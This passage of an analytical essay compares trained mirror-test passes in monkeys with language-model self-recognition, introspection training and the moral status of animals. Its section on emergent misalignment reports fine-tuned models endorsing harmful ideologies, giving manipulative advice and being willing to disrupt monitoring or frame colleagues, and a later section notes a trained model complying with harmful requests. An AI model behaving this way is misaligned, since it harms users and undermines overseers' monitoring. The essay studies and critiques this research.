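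Zhou and colleagues' formula classifies the text's authorship before they change the activations, and the change is strong enough to make the model give the formula's answer. The gains in accuracy therefore mostly measure how good the formula is, and don't show that the model can access anything it couldn't before. The same method could presumably make a model correctly answer whether Hemingway wrote a text, provided that its activations differed for his prose.

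Zhou and colleagues do not report whether Llama's activations separate Qwen's texts from ChatGPT's as well as Qwen's own activations do. If Llama's do, Qwen's activations carry no special information about its own writing, and the difference in them has nothing to do with the self. Fine-tuning at least makes the trained model itself produce an answer for each new pair.

### Recognition and emergent misalignment

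A model can also lose the ability to recognise its own text after it is fine-tuned for something else. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task leads a model to behave badly in unrelated contexts. For instance, a model trained only to write insecure code may start to endorse harmful ideologies or give manipulative advice. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suspected that such fine-tuning disrupts the character the model acquired in post-training.

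The experiments used GPT-4.1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 36-billion-parameter model called Seed. The models were fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice, insecure code or unpopular taste in art, though not every model was trained on every dataset. Recognition of their own text fell to about chance in every combination except Seed trained on unpopular taste. Most of the models also became confused about their identity. Asked "Who are you?" 100 times, they gave many different answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer. But GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still named itself reliably, even though it could no longer pick out its own summaries.

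Tagade and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment by training the models on 2,000 pairs of XSUM summaries to pick their own summary over one by Claude 2.1. They measured misalignment by the models' untruthful answers, their replies to eight open-ended questions, and their willingness to disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague in invented scenarios. For GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular taste, recognition training lowered average misalignment from 0.49 to nearly the original model's 0.03.

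Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions worked just as well as recognition training, leaving all four versions between 0.05 and 0.08. None of those other tasks involves questions about the model itself, so the improvement from recognition training is not good evidence that the model recovered a sense of itself. On Qwen, recognition training also reduced misalignment, but less than the other three did. On Seed, it did better than general knowledge and mostly worse than correct advice.

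In a further control, Tagade and colleagues trained misaligned versions of Qwen to count words. This reduced the misalignment caused by training on unpopular taste and financial advice, both of which had made the model worse at counting words. It did not reduce the misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice, which had made the model better at counting. Restoring almost any damaged ability may therefore help, and recognition is one of the abilities that harmful training damages.

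There is another reason to doubt that the training restored an earlier self. Tagade and colleagues took the summaries from whichever version of the model they were about to train, so when they were reversing misalignment, the model was learning to recognise the writing of its misaligned version. That version's news summaries may have looked much like the original model's, but the labels did not mark the original's writing as the model's own.

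The evidence for an effect specific to recognition is stronger when recognition training comes before the harmful fine-tuning. Tagade and colleagues also tried this order, to see whether it would protect the models. On GPT-4.1, recognition training was the only treatment that improved all four measures. On Qwen, training on correct financial and medical advice made the later damage from risky financial advice worse, while recognition training reduced it. No treatment was best in every case, but recognition training was the only one that never made misalignment substantially worse.

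Tagade and colleagues think self-recognition training strengthens the model's character. Alternatively, training on summary recognition may change the model's opinions less than training on advice does, leaving less for the harmful training to interact with. None of the alternative treatments asked a model to choose between two summaries by any other criterion. Training it to pick Claude's summary, or the longer one, would show whether the word "you" in the question matters.

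### Training on random labels

The closest experiment to that control used random labels. Tagade and colleagues kept the same question and the same kind of summary pairs but chose the "correct" answer at random, so the model learned to claim its own summary half the time and Claude's the other half. If a disturbed sense of identity contributes to misalignment, this training should make misalignment worse.

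It did so in both Qwen and Seed, whether the random labels came before or after the harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every version of GPT-4.1 that had gone through both stages, so Tagade and colleagues could not measure its behaviour. They treat the rejection as evidence of severe misalignment, but it doesn't show how severe the misalignment was or what the random labels added.

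The result rules out the idea that practice at comparing summaries protects a model regardless of which answers it is trained to give. It doesn't establish that confusion about identity did the harm, because random labels also train a model to give answers unrelated to the question. A model trained on random answers to "Which summary is longer?" might get worse in the same way. If it didn't, there would be much stronger evidence that confusion about identity caused the harm.

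Another experiment gives that case some support. Qwen's default instructions, which are normally present during fine-tuning, identify it as Qwen. When Tagade and colleagues removed them during the harmful training, all three sets caused less misalignment, and risky financial advice caused less than half as much. Harmful training may do more damage when it is attached to the model's usual character. That character could be the same default Assistant whose style Llama seemed to recognise in G.'s experiments, so recognition and good behaviour might decline together without either causing the other. Tagade and colleagues say their treatments could work whether or not a model's ability to pick out its own summaries amounts to genuine self-knowledge.

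### Training models to report their internal states

Accurate reports by a model about its own activations would be better evidence of self-knowledge than recognising its own text, because anyone can read the text but the person asking the questions can't normally see the activations. Researchers can test such reports by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asking whether it notices anything unusual. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, without training for the task, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

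In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven smaller models to do this. To get the pattern for "London", for example, they recorded a model's activations when it was asked about London and subtracted its average activations for neutral words. They trained the models on 500 concepts and included cases with random noise, with nothing added, and with a question that suggested the wrong concept.

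Seven models were then tested on 121 new concepts. The best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, detected 96% of them, up from 8% before training. It named 71% correctly and never reported a concept when there was none. The weakest detected only 43%.

The ability to report therefore transfers to concepts outside the training, but it transfers poorly to patterns made in a different way. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried ten other methods of calculating a concept's pattern on one of the models, adjusting all the patterns to the same strength. The model usually detected patterns that pointed in nearly the same direction as those from training, and almost never detected the rest. It had learned to notice a particular kind of insertion rather than unusual states in general. All of these states were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would report their ordinary states any better.

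Fonseca Rivera and Africa believe that fine-tuning redirected a process the model already had. In the untrained model, an inserted pattern changed from layer to layer in a similarly predictable way but did not lead to a report. This is limited evidence of hidden introspection, since anything added to a network's activations affects later layers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence of some existing ability in *Latent Introspection*, where they found that models could detect earlier insertions without any fine-tuning. As Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe that work, signs of detection appear inside the model and are then suppressed in its last layers.

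The training had serious side effects. The model Gemma fell from 83% to 13% on a test of school mathematics, though slightly weaker fine-tuning recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. The trained models were much better at noticing inserted patterns, but the patterns pushed them into wrong answers more often than before, so learning to report interference evidently did not help them resist it. Even with nothing inserted, Qwen complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before.

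Lindsey sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness, and they can be applied to both kinds of training. A model's report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must not be able to work out the answer by reading its own output. And it must represent the fact that it is in that state, not only put the state into words. The trained detectors meet the first two conditions for the patterns they have learned, and probably the third, because the insertion comes before they have written anything. Lindsey does not claim to have shown the fourth directly, even in his own experiments. A model that picks out its own old summary fails the third condition, however accurate it is, because it gets the answer by reading that summary.

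### A style classifier or self-knowledge

A model that recognises its own writing by reading it could still be using knowledge of itself, as a person does when they recognise an old letter they wrote. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have produced a style classifier, which has learned to answer "mine" to texts with certain features and would have learned another author's features just as easily.

Testing on new topics is the easiest check, and GPT-3.5 passed a modest version of it by succeeding across two news collections. Passing shows that a model has done more than memorise its training examples, but does little to rule out a style classifier, because an author's style usually persists from one topic to another. Poems, computer code or arguments would be a harder test than more news.

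A more demanding test is to disguise the style of the model's text. Panickssery and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the text until the model can no longer recognise it, to see whether its preference for the text also disappears. The same method could show what recognition depends on. If a trained model still picked out its text after another model had rewritten every sentence, it would have to be using something other than wording, such as which facts it tends to mention. Failure would be harder to interpret, since many people would also fail to recognise their own essay after a thorough rewrite. Another useful test would be to have a second model imitate the first one's style. A classifier should label the imitations as the first model's text, but so might a model that knew its own style and had nothing else to go on.

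The most useful comparison would be to train a different model on the same labels. For example, researchers could take the pairs used to train GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries and use them to train Llama 2 to pick out GPT-3.5's. If both models started with similar general ability and learned equally well from the same number of examples, being the author would have given GPT-3.5 no advantage. If GPT-3.5 needed far fewer examples, or coped better with new topics and disguised text, it would seem to have information about its writing that the labels did not provide. GPT-3.5 should also be trained to recognise Llama 2's summaries, in case one model learns faster or one style is easier to spot. Neither Panickssery and colleagues nor Tagade and colleagues report such a comparison, so their results are compatible with ordinary classification by a model that happens to have been trained to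 recognise its own text.

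## What passing after training can show about self-awareness

Researchers can train a fresh copy of a language model differently, but they can't return a trained monkey to its untrained state, so what the monkey's pass shows depends heavily on argument. People who dispute what the trained monkeys' passes show broadly agree that the animals touched the marks. They disagree about why untrained monkeys fail and what a pass would show in any animal.

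### Teaching the answers to a test

Anderson and Gallup's case against trained passes has three steps:

1. Chimpanzees inspect themselves in mirrors because they have an underlying sense of self, which they also use in their dealings with others.
2. Enough rewarded practice can make an animal touch a mark on its face whether or not it has a sense of self.
3. So a touch that follows such practice is little evidence of a sense of self.

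Gallup asked in Scientific American whether learning the correct answers to an IQ test would make people more intelligent. Frans de Waal is harsher in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*. He thinks responses shaped by thousands of rewarded trials are about as good evidence of self-awareness as a monkey's learning to type a line from *Hamlet* is of literary talent.

The second step seems right, and the conclusion follows. But Anderson and Gallup go further than that when they call the monkeys' behaviour a simulation "rather than self-recognition itself". Someone who has memorised the answers to an intelligence test may also be very intelligent, and their score is no longer evidence either way.

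The analogy also depends on what the training taught. It fits the first Shanghai experiment well, because the monkeys earned food for touching their faces and then took a test that counted touches to the face. The second experiment is more like teaching a clever adult to read after she has done badly on a written intelligence test because she couldn't read it. Her score will rise when she retakes the test, although her intelligence hasn't changed, and the second score will be the better measure. Learning to reach accurately with a mirror may likewise have made the test a better measure of the monkeys' self-recognition without changing that ability.

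Anderson and Gallup also have to explain why learning does not count against apes. According to Gallup, chimpanzees start to inspect themselves after two or three days with a mirror, so they too learn before they pass. Anderson and Gallup stress that nobody coaxes or trains them. But the lack of a teacher can't be the deciding difference, since a chimpanzee that uses a mirror to get food out of its teeth is also rewarded.

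A better principle is that learning weakens a pass as evidence of self-awareness to the extent that it taught the response that counts as passing. This would explain why Gallup values a chimpanzee's first look inside its own mouth more than its later touches to the dye. But by the same principle, the monkeys' self-inspection in their home cages still counts as evidence, because nobody had rewarded it. Anderson and Gallup could still object that the monkeys' behaviour was too simple and repetitive to compare with a chimpanzee's, but that objection would not depend on the monkeys having been trained.

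### Removing an obstacle

Researchers at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai think training removed an obstacle. They suggest that monkeys fail the test because they cannot link places in a mirror to places on the body, not because they lack "bodily self-consciousness". They argue that the second experiment taught the monkeys only this link, using a board rather than their faces. Since the monkeys then passed the test and inspected themselves, the researchers argue, they must already have had whatever else self-recognition requires.

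Unlike the intelligence-test analogy, this explains how a few weeks of touching a spot on a board could help a monkey pass the test. The training seems much more likely to help a monkey use a self-concept it already has than to give it one.

However, "whatever else self-recognition requires" may be little. If a monkey needs only skill with mirrors and an interest in its own fur, training may have revealed only that interest. Training may also have taught the monkeys more than the link, if Paukner is right that they came to understand mirrors better in general.

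Bodily self-consciousness is also a weaker claim than self-awareness in the full sense. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020) distinguishes a minimal grade, in which an animal registers the difference between itself and the world, from a second, in which it is aware of its own body as a persisting object. An animal plausibly needs the second grade to pass the mark test, but it could have it without being able to think about its past or its character. News reports tend to miss the distinction between bodily self-consciousness and full self-awareness. *Monkeys taught to pass mirror self-awareness test* (2017) says the Shanghai team concluded that the monkeys have self-awareness, but the abstract it reprints mentions only bodily self-consciousness.

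It is also unclear what would refute the obstacle view. Its supporters can say that training revealed the capacity if a monkey passes, and that the training was inadequate if it fails. To avoid this, they would have to state in advance how accurately a monkey must reach by mirror before it should start to inspect itself. A monkey that met that standard and never inspected itself would then count against the view. Two of the seven monkeys in the first experiment showed no self-directed behaviour in their home cages. If those two had learned the link as well as the other five, something else was preventing the behaviour.

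Tests without mirrors could provide another check. De Waal mentions that researchers have studied when macaques can tell a cursor they control on a screen from one that moves by itself. If training only reveals a capacity the monkeys already have, those that do well on such tasks beforehand might need less mirror training. If performance on the tasks were unrelated to the amount of training needed, it would be harder to argue that the tasks and the mirror test rely on the same existing sense of self.

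### Passing without a self-concept

Heyes rejects the assumption, shared by Gallup and many of his opponents, that a spontaneous pass reveals self-awareness. In 1996 she wrote that she and Robert Mitchell both doubted that a self-concept explains self-recognition, but she thought Mitchell relied on evidence that could not settle the question.

Her case can be put in terms of two abilities that an animal needs to inspect itself with a mirror. It must distinguish sights that depend on its own body from other sights, and use the former to guide its movements. It can do both without thinking about itself, so neither ability requires a self-concept. The first ability is not unusual. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* points out that any complex animal that moves around has to separate changes in what it senses caused by its own movements from changes in the world.

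Monkeys are the main difficulty for this view. They move about without confusing themselves with their surroundings, and they can use mirrors to find things, but they don't normally use them to inspect themselves. If passing requires only those two abilities, it is puzzling that monkeys fail. Heyes could answer, based on the second Shanghai experiment, that the monkeys may have lacked only precision. Chang and colleagues use the result to credit monkeys with bodily self-consciousness, but a sceptic could use it to argue that a chimpanzee's pass shows only precise use of a mirror.

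Epstein's pigeons showed only that conditioning is another way to pass the test. A pass can still be good evidence of self-awareness in an animal that was not trained to pass. Similarly, some people pass an intelligence test by memorising the answers, but a high score is still good evidence about somebody who has never seen them. Nautilus therefore goes too far in drawing a similar conclusion from the pigeons, that if simple conditioning can produce a pass, the test does not indicate self-awareness.

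Mitchell gives a fuller account of how an animal could come to recognise itself. The animal matches the movements it feels with those it sees, and if it also understands that mirrors show things that are really somewhere else, it can conclude that the image is of its own body.

*Multisensory integration and belief in the self* describes how this might happen in a macaque. The macaque first takes its reflection for another monkey, but the other monkey moves exactly when it does. When the macaque touches itself, it feels the touch and sees it happen to the other monkey. The fur in the mirror looks soft, but the glass feels cold and hard. The macaque may then stop treating the reflection as a companion and ignore it, or it may resolve the conflict by taking the body in the mirror as its own. Most macaques seem to ignore the reflection, and the account doesn't explain why. Perhaps training helps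 by making the match between sight and feeling harder to ignore.

The account also has to explain why some animals detect matching movement but still fail, as Wittek and colleagues think pigeons do. Mitchell could reply that noticing when something moves is easier than matching the shape of a movement to how it feels, and that pigeons may manage only the easier task.

The photograph tests on cleaner wrasse raise a different problem, because a photograph does not move. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda and colleagues also showed composite photographs to fish that had passed the mark test. The fish became less aggressive towards their own face on a stranger's body, but stayed aggressive towards a stranger's face on their own body. Kohda and colleagues infer that each fish has a mental image of its face. Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness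 in fish?*, objects that some other mechanism might explain the result, and that even a mental image would show only one "tiny" aspect of private self-awareness. Mitchell's account could still hold either way, since a fish might first learn which face is its own by matching movements at the mirror and then remember it.

### Self-awareness in degrees

De Waal thinks it is a mistake to ask whether an animal has self-awareness or lacks it. He argues that complex abilities evolve in small steps from simpler ones that many species share, so related species should rarely differ completely. He adds that every animal needs some self-concept. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will bear its weight before landing on it, and whether it is strong enough to win a fight before starting one.

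He supports this with evidence that monkeys treat a reflection as something between a stranger and themselves. Female capuchins made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflection than with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times more. The difference appeared when they first saw the mirror, so they had not learned it during the experiment. A macaque's heart rate rises and then falls when it meets a stranger, but falls at once when it sees a mirror.

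This helps make sense of species that use mirrors and still fail the mark test, but it doesn't establish that they have the same ability as chimpanzees to a lesser degree. A monkey might react differently to its reflection simply because the reflection behaves oddly. And if judging a branch is enough for a self-concept, so many animals have one that the term does little to distinguish chimpanzees from macaques. De Waal's general point about evolution is reasonable, but gradual change in brains can still produce an ability that one species has and a related one lacks.

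De Waal dismisses trained responses as meaningless, yet he says that training, or a mark that the animal can feel as well as see, can "lift" macaques to a level closer to self-recognition. These claims are compatible if the trained response is worthless as evidence but the animal learns something else during training. The useful evidence would then be its untrained behaviour. However, de Waal bases his account of monkeys on experiments in which they felt something on their heads or faces. He does not discuss the 2017 experiment, in which they learned from a spot on a board.

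If he is right, it is more useful to ask how far the monkey was from passing before training than whether it is self-aware. The amount of training is only a rough guide to that distance. Epstein's pigeons needed 10 to 15 hours and the monkeys needed weeks, but few people would conclude that pigeons were closer to self-awareness. The monkeys had to learn much greater precision, and they later did much more with the mirror.

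### What a pass is worth

Some invented numbers can show how training affects the value of a pass as evidence of self-awareness. Imagine 1,000 animals, each with a 20% chance of being self-aware, so about 200 are and 800 are not. Suppose half of the self-aware animals and 2% of the others would pass the mark test without training. Then about 100 self-aware animals and 16 others pass, so about 86% of the animals that pass are self-aware.

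Now suppose that experimenters reward the animals for touching marks on their faces, and that 95% of the 200 self-aware animals and 90% of the 800 others pass after this training. Then 190 self-aware animals and 720 others pass, so only 21% of those that pass are self-aware. Suppose also that 60% of the self-aware animals and 20% of the others show unrewarded transfer, such as inspecting themselves in ways nobody taught them. Then 120 self-aware animals and 160 others show it, so 43% of those that show it are self-aware.

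| What the animal does | Chance if self-aware | Chance if not | Probability of self-awareness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes spontaneously | 50% | 2% | 86% |
| Passes after direct training | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Shows unrewarded transfer | 60% | 20% | 43% |

In general, if P is the probability of self-awareness beforehand, a is the chance of the behaviour in a self-aware animal and b is the chance in any other, the new probability is

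aP / (aP + b(1 − P))

The ratio of a to b determines how much a pass changes the estimate. It is 25 for a spontaneous pass, 3 for transfer and barely above 1 for a directly trained pass. A directly trained pass is therefore almost no evidence of self-awareness, but it does not lower the estimate below the original 20%. An animal that was self-aware before training is still self-aware afterwards, so passing after training is no reason to think that it lacks the capacity.

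The trained monkeys belonged to a species that normally fails, which also affects the estimate. On these numbers, 100 self-aware animals and 784 others fail without training, so a failure lowers the probability of self-awareness from 20% to about 11%. If an animal then shows unrewarded transfer after training, the probability rises to about 28%, assuming that the earlier failure doesn't affect the chance of transfer. This is higher than the original 20% but well below the 86% for a spontaneous pass.

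Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) propose in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* that many failures are false negatives, meaning that the test misses a capacity the animals have. If only 10% of self-aware animals passed spontaneously, a failure would lower the estimated chance that an animal is self-aware only slightly, from 20% to about 19%.

Much of the dispute is about what the numbers in the table should be. Heyes would presumably reject the figure of 2% for animals without self-awareness that pass spontaneously. If it were 30%, a spontaneous pass would raise the estimate only to 29%. Paukner's explanation suggests a figure higher than 20% for transfer in animals without self-awareness. At 50%, transfer would raise the estimate only to 23%. If supporters of the obstacle view could show that the figure was 5%, transfer would raise the estimate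 to 75%. De Waal would object to sorting the animals into two groups, though the same calculation could compare several levels of self-awareness.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Unrewarded self-exploration is the only proposed test that experimenters have clearly tried on trained monkeys. Researchers reported it in both Shanghai experiments, and Bretas and colleagues reported it in their single macaque. Liu and colleagues report that in the second Shanghai experiment, trained monkeys facing a mirrored wall directed more behaviour at their genitals and other parts of their bodies than untrained monkeys did. But if Paukner is right, skill with mirrors could explain this without any change in the monkeys' sense of self.

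Rajala and colleagues' monkeys with head implants complicate the obstacle view because they had not been trained to reach precisely. If they recognised themselves, the Shanghai training is not the only way to bring out self-recognition, and some monkeys may lack motivation more than skill.

If experimenters take the mirror away for a time and then put it back, as Anderson and Gallup propose, they should look for threats and other social behaviour towards the reflection. Whether the monkeys still touch marks would be a poor measure, because a rewarded habit can last a long time. Threats would be more informative than indifference, since a trained monkey that ignored its reflection might have learned only that monkeys in mirrors are harmless.

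Anderson and Gallup also suggested Menzel's task, in which an animal finds hidden food by watching the reflection of its own hand. They predicted that trained monkeys with an integrated sense of self should solve it easily, or at least much faster than untrained macaques. This would have been a reasonable test of the monkeys in the first Shanghai experiment. It would tell us less about those in the second, because they had spent weeks reaching for a spot they could see only in a mirror, and their success would look more like practice than transfer. Their reaction to the reflected hand would be more useful to observe, because Menzel's rhesus monkeys threatened their own hands in the mirror.

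Even that reaction would need careful interpretation. Anderson and Gallup report that when doctors temporarily switch off the right side of a person's brain, the person often mistakes their own hand for somebody else's. They argue from this that the right side of the human brain is involved in recognising oneself. The finding also suggests that a person can fail to recognise their own hand without losing every other form of self-awareness.

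Distorting mirrors might work better for the monkeys in the second experiment. In 1996 Kitchen and colleagues gave six chimpanzees convex and concave mirrors and one that produced three images. All six had passed the ordinary mark test, and they used each new mirror to direct behaviour at their own bodies the first time they saw it. A monkey that had learned where to reach for each position in a flat mirror should miss at first with a distorting one. If it kept exploring its body and corrected its reach, it would at least have learned something more general than a set of positions.

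Anderson and Gallup's last proposal is to look at whether trained monkeys become more like apes in their social abilities. Gallup thinks the sense of self behind mirror self-recognition also supports empathy, consolation and taking another's perspective. Children in Western cultures start to recognise themselves at about the age when they begin to pretend, use personal pronouns and show concern for others, according to *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*. Gong, too, told CBS News that self-awareness is related to social abilities.

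A lack of improvement would count against the idea that training creates self-awareness, but not against the idea that training uncovers it, because monkeys that had the capacity all along could have been using it with one another before anyone gave them a mirror. A test of the obstacle view should therefore look for these abilities in *untrained* monkeys. If Gallup is right about the connection and untrained monkeys have none of these abilities, they probably had no hidden sense of self.

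In their 2017 account of the two Shanghai experiments, Liu and colleagues mention no test after a break from mirrors, no hidden-hand test and no measure of social abilities, so all three questions still seem open for those monkeys. Such tests should include monkeys trained for equally long on a task without a mirror, because weeks of handling and rewards might themselves change social behaviour.

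### Systems trained on human text

Anderson and Gallup see little difference between training a monkey to pass the mirror test and programming a robot to pass it. Language models are a harder case because nobody has to program them to talk about themselves. They learn to do so from text by people who describe their feelings, recognise themselves in mirrors and argue about consciousness.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the resulting difficulty the gaming problem. A system trained on human text can reproduce the signs that people use to detect sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure, whether or not it is sentient. "Gaming" does not imply that the system intends to fool anyone. A model can describe pain convincingly because it has learned how people describe pain, whereas an injured animal does not learn to nurse its wound from human descriptions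 of suffering.

Learning from human text raises the chance that a system without feelings will show signs of them, just as direct training raises the chance that an animal without self-awareness will touch a mark. The signs are then weak evidence of feelings, but that is not evidence that feelings are absent. The same applies to what a model says about itself. Claude named a body colour even when its simulated room contained no mirror. Fine-tuning can teach a model to claim its own summaries, but this doesn't show that it has any special knowledge of itself.

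The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed testing a system that developers have kept away from human text about consciousness and inner experience. An examiner could ask it, for example, whether it could exist without its body. If the system readily understood such questions, or raised them itself, it could not simply be repeating what people had written. Gallup anaesthetised his chimpanzees before marking them for a similar reason, so that they could learn about the marks only from the mirror.

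Keeping a language model away from talk about minds is much harder than keeping a chimpanzee from seeing someone paint its brow. Ordinary stories are full of people who want, remember and dream, so developers would have to remove a great deal of training text. The model could piece together the ideas from what was left if they removed too little, and might not understand the questions if they removed too much. The examiner could also give the answer away, since a question about leaving one's body already contains most of the idea.

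A failure would also be hard to interpret. Babies and chimpanzees can feel pain but cannot discuss whether they might survive without their bodies. A conscious machine might likewise have no interest in the question or lack the concepts to answer it. Success would not persuade people who think that only living things can be conscious, because they would suspect that the machine had worked out the right things to say without feeling anything.

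Inserting a concept into a model's activations partly avoids the gaming problem, because the model cannot learn from its training text which concept was inserted. But a model could have accurate access to its own workings without feeling anything.

### Why moral status is a separate question

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Many philosophers think that the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status. The mark test doesn't measure that capacity, and an animal that fails the test may still suffer a great deal. The first Shanghai experiment relied on the monkeys feeling an irritating laser on their faces before they could pass the test.

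It would be dangerous to treat a pass as a requirement for moral concern. Few people would dismiss a one-year-old's pain because she ignores the rouge on her nose. Roosters also fail the mark test, and Hillemacher and colleagues note that people use more than 19 billion chickens a year for meat and eggs. If chickens can suffer, failing the test does not make hurting them less wrong.

Passing is not enough to establish moral status either. A Nao robot can reach for a sticky note on its face, but there is no reason to think it minds having one there. Learning to pass presumably does not change a monkey's ability to suffer, so the training gives it no new claim to protection from pain.

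Self-awareness could still matter morally in other ways. Some philosophers think that a being that can think about its own future loses more when it dies, because death frustrates its plans and hopes. But an animal can recognise its face without thinking about its future. To find out whether a trained monkey has such an interest in its future, researchers would have to study how it remembers and plans, which they could do without a mirror.
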